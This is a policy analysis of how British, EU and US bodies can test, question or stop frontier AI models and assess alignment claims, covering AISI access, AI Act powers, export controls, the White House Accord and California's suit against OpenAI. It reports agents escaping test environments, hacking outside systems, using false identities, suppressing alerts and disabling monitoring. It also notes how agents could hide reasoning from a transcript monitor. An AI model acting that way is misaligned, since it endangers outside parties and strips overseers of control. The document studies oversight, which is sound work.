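On 8 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan, who became Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister later that month, told Parliament that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The same week, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK might not be able to rely even on its allies for access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

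The committee's worry was realistic. In June, the US Department of Commerce had required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The controls lasted until 1 July.

AISI's access to new models came into question in September. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

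On 12 October, after talks with the US government and the developers, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When journalists asked how secure this access was, he expressed confidence that the tests would go ahead, but said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

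### The dispute over legislation

At the end of AISI's first year, some observers expected it to gain legal powers soon. The headline of *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, describes the testing as "ahead of statutory powers". AISI had gained no such powers by October 2026.

In May 2025, a petition on the UK Parliament's website asked for AISI to become a statutory body with the right to evaluate new models before release and block any that posed a threat. The government promises to respond to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, but Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 and projected a final total of 84.

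The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a more influential proposal in July 2026. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability, but said it relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to anyone who could act on its findings. The petition would have given the powers to AISI itself. A separate regulator might let AISI remain a research partner while another body held those powers, although developers would probably be more guarded if they knew that AISI was passing on its findings.

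Narayan defended the voluntary system in August, after the incident with the 122 runs, but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The law firm TLT (2026) reports that he would consider regulation if voluntary safeguards no longer protected the public.

He sounded firmer in his October speech. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, though this was only a request, and said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

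The most concrete plan in the speech was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the changes would cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are reported and reviewed. Polo noted that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not to AI companies. Even a duty on developers would apply only after something had gone wrong, so it would not require anyone to check an alignment claim before release.

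Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, had introduced a far more drastic bill in September. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence, which it defines by a system's ability to seriously damage national security by overriding or bypassing human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, drafted it. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The main aim of Sobel's bill is also to stop superintelligence from being built, rather than to review methods for aligning it.

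The best argument for the voluntary system is that developers give AISI access and information that a law might struggle to secure. They let it switch off their filters, test their internal monitors and learn how they build their models. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the law required and have lawyers check every answer. The two sides could spend months arguing over whether a duty to submit "the model" also covered the tools and internet access that turn it into an agent, which seem to matter a great deal, judging by the 122 runs. A developer could also respond by delaying the release of its models in Britain or by not releasing them there.

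A regulator can have legal powers and still cooperate with companies, as the FDA does when it agrees on trial designs in advance. If a regulator could compel developers as a last resort, they would still have reasons to help AISI informally, since that would usually be quicker and less public than a formal order. Relying on goodwill also gives AISI a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests. Its report on Mythos 5 suggests that it will publish awkward findings anyway, although in that case it also had its own security failure to explain. Above all, cooperation only helps AISI find problems. If it found just before a release that a model was dangerous, and the developer disagreed, it could warn ministers and the public but could not delay the release.

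However, a British law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would not have solved September's problem, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. Such a law would have more force when a developer wanted British customers, because refusing the test would cost it money.

Parliament would also have to decide what test result should stop a release. In the July tests, agents broke the limits in 10 of 122 runs, under conditions that no ordinary customer would encounter. One regulator might keep Mythos 5 off the market over that result, and another might only require closer monitoring when the model has internet access.

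## What can the European Commission's AI Office demand?

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a frontier developer, test the developer's models and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers exist to enforce developers' duties under the Act, so the Office would examine an alignment method only if a developer relied on it to meet one of those duties. Even then, the Act does not oblige the Office to reach a verdict.

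The strictest duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The annotated *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the European market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, a company that provides such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents.

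The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address. The Act does not specify how, so a company could try to align its model, restrict who may use it, or monitor it closely enough to catch misbehaviour.

### From an alert to a fine

A case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under *Article 90* of the Act (European Commission edition), the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then use its powers but does not have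 to, and it can also act without an alert.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The panel can ask the Commission to do so. A provider's lawyers may write the answer, but the provider remains responsible if it is incomplete or misleading.

*Article 92* lets the Office run its own evaluation of the model, either to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to the model, or through other means, including source code.

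*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes this access much broader than ordinary customers' access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a developer that could see the test questions might train the next version to pass them.

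Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Under *Article 101*, a provider that ignores one of these requests, or refuses to hand over information or access, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks the Act's rules intentionally or negligently. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

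Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

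### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is too general to specify which tests an engineer should run. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. Under one measure, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the developer itself decides whether to develop, release or use a model, based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

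The Code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this evaluation only if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. It would show this by comparing the two models' benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture.

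The "similarly safe" exception works poorly for alignment. Two models with the same architecture and nearly the same benchmark scores could pursue different goals if developers trained them differently, and the benchmarks may not reveal the difference. If a developer's main safety claim is that it has changed the training, similarity to its previous model is weak evidence that the new one is safe.

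The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers have not signed.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act. The second paragraph of *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This is the nearest the Act comes to a procedure for submitting an alignment method. Meta could in principle submit its own method and argue that it reduces the risk of loss of control as well as the Code's measures would. But only a company that provides an advanced model can do this, and the provision sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment.

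### Testing a developer's claim

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code builds a coding agent. Earlier versions sometimes hid their mistakes and tried to bypass restrictions. The developer now says that a new training method has stopped this behaviour and that the agent is safe to release.

The developer assesses the risk, arranges an outside evaluation unless an exception applies, and makes its own decision without needing the Office's approval. If the Office has doubts, it will probably talk to the developer first. The Commission's FAQ answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough.

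The Office could then use Article 91 to demand the evidence behind the claim. It might ask how many versions of the method the developer tried, whether any failed, and whether the agent had trained on tasks resembling the final tests. The answers could reveal a badly designed experiment, but they would cover only the developer's own work.

If those answers did not settle the matter, the Office could test the claim itself under Article 92. Evaluators could give the agent tasks the developer had never seen and look for signs that it behaves better when it recognises a test. They would also want to compare it with a copy trained without the new method, because otherwise they could not tell whether the method had caused the improvement. The implementing regulation does not mention such copies, so the developer might argue that it does not have to provide one.

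If the evaluators caught the agent deceiving its users, the Commission would have good grounds to act. It could require the developer to monitor the agent more closely or withdraw it, or it could accept the developer's binding promise to keep the agent away from sensitive systems until further tests were complete. If the developer refused to comply, the Commission could fine it.

The Commission would find it harder to act if its evaluators found nothing wrong but remained unconvinced. It can require a provider to reduce a risk only if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and a lack of proof might not qualify. The Commission could argue instead that the provider broke Article 55 by failing to assess the risk properly, but the Act sets no pass mark for alignment that would settle the argument. The provider therefore bears a heavier burden of proof than a patent applicant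 but a lighter one than a drug maker.

If the Office dropped the case, it would only be deciding not to act against one provider over one model. That decision would not certify the training method, and another company could not cite it as proof that the method works.

### Who may complain

MiguelDev, who wanted a skilled team to assess his shutdown method, could not start this process. The Office has opened three reporting channels, all for alleged violations.

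Article 89 of the Act gives the right to complain about providers of general-purpose models only to "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant give its views before deciding to close them without a fine. Anyone can use a separate Commission tool, but it covers AI systems that the Office supervises and excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

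| Channel | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Possible violations of the Act, reported anonymously if they wish |

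If MiguelDev built an app on an OpenAI model, he could complain to the AI Office that OpenAI had not tested the model properly. He could cite his own method as evidence that a better safeguard existed, but the Office would be judging OpenAI's conduct and could decide the case without testing his method. Writing to a member of the scientific panel would not help much either. The panel's alerts are about dangerous models, so even a sympathetic majority could not use an alert to have a promising method examined.

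### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose company represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some providers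 because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

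According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent both companies more specific questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A demand for documents can't uncover an incident that the company has missed.

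Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models that a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, such as use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

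This dispute matters for alignment because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. If the lawyers are right, the Office would have little power over a model that a developer kept for its own research, however doubtful the developer's claim to have aligned it. On the official's reading, the Office would have a case only after the model had got out of the company.

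By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might not lead to quick penalties. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, and in the first year it opened several cases but imposed no fines, according to Christoph.

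### Can the Office judge the evidence?

Before its powers took effect, the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK AISI, which does not have to enforce any law.

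In May, before the new recruits arrived, Christoph called the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing and evaluation.

These numbers are probably enough to spot weak evidence in a developer's documents and to investigate a few models closely, but unlikely to be enough to check every developer's alignment claims with each new release. Cybersecurity experts are well placed to investigate how an agent escaped a test environment, but it takes different skills to judge whether training has removed a model's tendency to deceive or has only taught it to behave during tests.

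The Office can hire outside experts for that, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of the qualified ones will have worked with the developers. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Disqualifying everyone with such a contract could exclude many of the people who know these models best, but with a more lenient approach, a developer's former contractor might judge that developer's alignment claim.

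## Who in the United States can order an assessment or stop a model?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. As of October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No federal agency has a general power to order tests of a frontier model or keep one off the market. But in June, a letter from the Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models.

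### CAISI and voluntary testing

The Department of Commerce's CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed twice, is the closest American equivalent of the UK AISI. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" but left its main role mostly unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

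The second change followed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that, for now, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. A federal document about testing "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot rather than the far more capable systems that alignment researchers mean by the term.

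CAISI's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangers to national security. NIST, the government's standards institute and CAISI's parent body, tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and does not list alignment among them. CAISI is supposed to look for covert, malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and it has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, so some of its work bears on alignment. But it has no duty to examine an American developer's claim that a model is aligned.

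CAISI does have good access to models. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and it can run tests in classified settings. Like the UK AISI, it depends on the developers' consent for all of this.

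President Trump built on these agreements in an executive order of 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A model that habitually deceived its operators but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not qualify. Developers of covered models may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release.

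Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order that rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The June suspension

In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone.

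The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which could also reveal weaknesses to an attacker. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, developers could hardly release anything new.

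Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later defended the decision before a House committee, saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also said BIS had not needed to consult other departments. The government has not published a technical finding that would let anyone check whether the jailbreak justified the order.

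The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, although the restriction applied to all foreigners. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

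Both sources of power concern exports, so the dispute is over whether letting a foreigner use a chatbot exports the model. Under US rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

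Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible with enough work, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the running version inside the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

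The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted organisations in the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* also quotes him as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds a lot like the licensing that the executive order had ruled out.

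None of the stated reasons involved alignment. A jailbreak test shows whether a person can misuse a model, but a model that resists every jailbreak can still pursue its own aims. A month after Commerce lifted the controls, the UK AISI saw agents running on Mythos 5 invent false identities and send malicious code to strangers. Reviewing the jailbreak would not have revealed that behaviour, because the agents did it without being tricked.

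The episode gave CAISI's voluntary tests some force. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". A developer might now cooperate with CAISI to avoid a letter from BIS, or withhold unfavorable results because CAISI's findings could lead to one.

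Members of both parties criticised the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation doesn't necessarily bring more security. A letter is quick, which would matter if a model posed an immediate danger. But Anthropic could not know beforehand what standard Fable 5 had to meet, and had no prescribed procedure for showing that the model had met it.

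Even if the courts accepted Commerce's reading, export controls would restrict only foreigners' access. A developer could keep training a misaligned model and let its American staff use it internally.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents that summer. The accord has four layers of checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

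Each company promises internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" and stop the models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

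The accord therefore explicitly covers alignment, unlike CAISI's remit. But the outside auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is aligned. For example, a company might monitor its agents by having a second model read their written reasoning. An auditor might confirm that the monitor reads every transcript and that staff follow up every alert. But if the agents had learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, the monitor could miss those thoughts while still operating as intended.

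The companies also keep control of the details. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies promise to meet regularly and develop standards. Each company could choose an auditor who shared its view of adequate monitoring. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in the technology. It may well do some good at companies that had no outside auditor before, but the accord itself sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

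Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar and head of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and help keep the United States ahead in AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend policies on subjects that include cybersecurity and how companies report breaches.

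Clayton can presumably ask a company how its audit is going, and a chief executive would have good reason to answer someone so close to the president. But the accord gives him no power to demand the auditor's report, reject an auditor or delay a release. The White House may also be taking over more of the technical work. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. The move could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also put the testers closer to officials whose job is to promote the industry.

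### The Federal Trade Commission

Even a voluntary public promise can have legal consequences for a company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising before they make them, under a policy from the 1980s. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. In other cases, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by considering the type of product and claim, the harm a false claim would do, and the benefit of a true one. It also considers the cost of producing the evidence and how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable.

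Suppose a developer advertises a coding agent as "proven never to deceive its users". The FTC could demand the studies behind the claim, and "nobody has caught it lying" would be a poor answer. The word "proven" would commit the developer to a standard that no current test of a language model could meet. Congress did not write the law behind this power with AI in mind, but it is the closest federal law comes to requiring evidence of alignment.

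A careful developer can avoid most of the difficulty by claiming less or by saying nothing about alignment. If it said only that deception fell by half on its internal tests, those tests would be enough support, however unrealistic they were. The experts the FTC would consult disagree about how much evidence is enough. The policy also doesn't help an outsider like MiguelDev, whose forum post wasn't advertising a product. He wanted an assessment, which a fine for overstating his results wouldn't provide.

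An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in late September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can collect documents in such an inquiry and close it without bringing a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, so he has to help keep American AI companies ahead while his agency decides whether any of them misled the public.

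### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The suit arose from the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta's office said the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

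Many of the allegations are about alignment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

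The suit makes two claims, both under laws much older than frontier AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents access other people's systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. To decide the nuisance claim, the court would have to weigh the danger of the tests against their social value.

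Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a violation. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

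Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. But the negligence ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that competitors having the same problem is not a complete defence. Pusateri also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since July. Some of the allegations came from OpenAI's own disclosures, so it would be unfortunate if the suit led other companies to publish less.

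No court has ruled on any of this. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers could obtain internal documents and question engineers under oath, and each side could call expert witnesses on whether the safeguards were adequate. That would be a more thorough examination than any American regulator has carried out in public. It would also cover a model before its release, a stage at which lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act applies. But the judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI misled or endangered people, and could do that without deciding whether any alignment method works.

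California has some additional influence over OpenAI through commitments the company made to the state when it restructured. A judgment against OpenAI would not bind other developers, whose models may be just as hard to control.

### State laws

Several states have written laws specifically for frontier developers. The main question for alignment is whether these laws require anyone outside the company to look at the evidence.

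California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining which catastrophic risks they test for and what they will do about them. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and its listed causes include a model evading its developer's control. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

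Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require anyone to approve the framework or the evidence behind it, so it is better at exposing a developer that violates its framework than one whose framework is too weak. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they are not required to use any.

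New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given the state grounds to stop a release, though someone would still have had to define an unreasonable risk. The final law, changed in negotiations with the governor, omits the prohibition.

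Illinois comes closest to compulsory review, with SB 315 requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. How much the audits reveal about alignment will depend on what the auditors have to judge. They can use records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own framework, but they would also need to test the model to judge whether the company's alignment method works. An annual audit might also come months after a company had released and replaced the model.

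Two California bills deal with AI auditors. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, set standards for their conduct and let people report misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused.

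The certification proposed in SB 813 is the closest of these to an official ruling on a safety claim. Supporters could reasonably argue that private specialists would adapt to new models faster than a legislature, and that legal protection would persuade companies to take part. But certifiers who depend on developers for business might compete to be lenient, and their mistakes would then make it harder for injured people to win in court. Developers would also have less reason to go beyond the certifier's checklist, which is a problem because nobody knows what the checklist should include.

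### Proposals in Congress

Congress was considering several ways to replace this mixture of letters, promises and lawsuits. In September, Senate negotiators led by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes two main provisions. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

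Under Anthropic's rival draft, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but could not suspend it alone.

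| | Commerce's June order | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department of Commerce | The federal government | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Threshold | A national security concern, without published details | A catastrophic risk that makes the model unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
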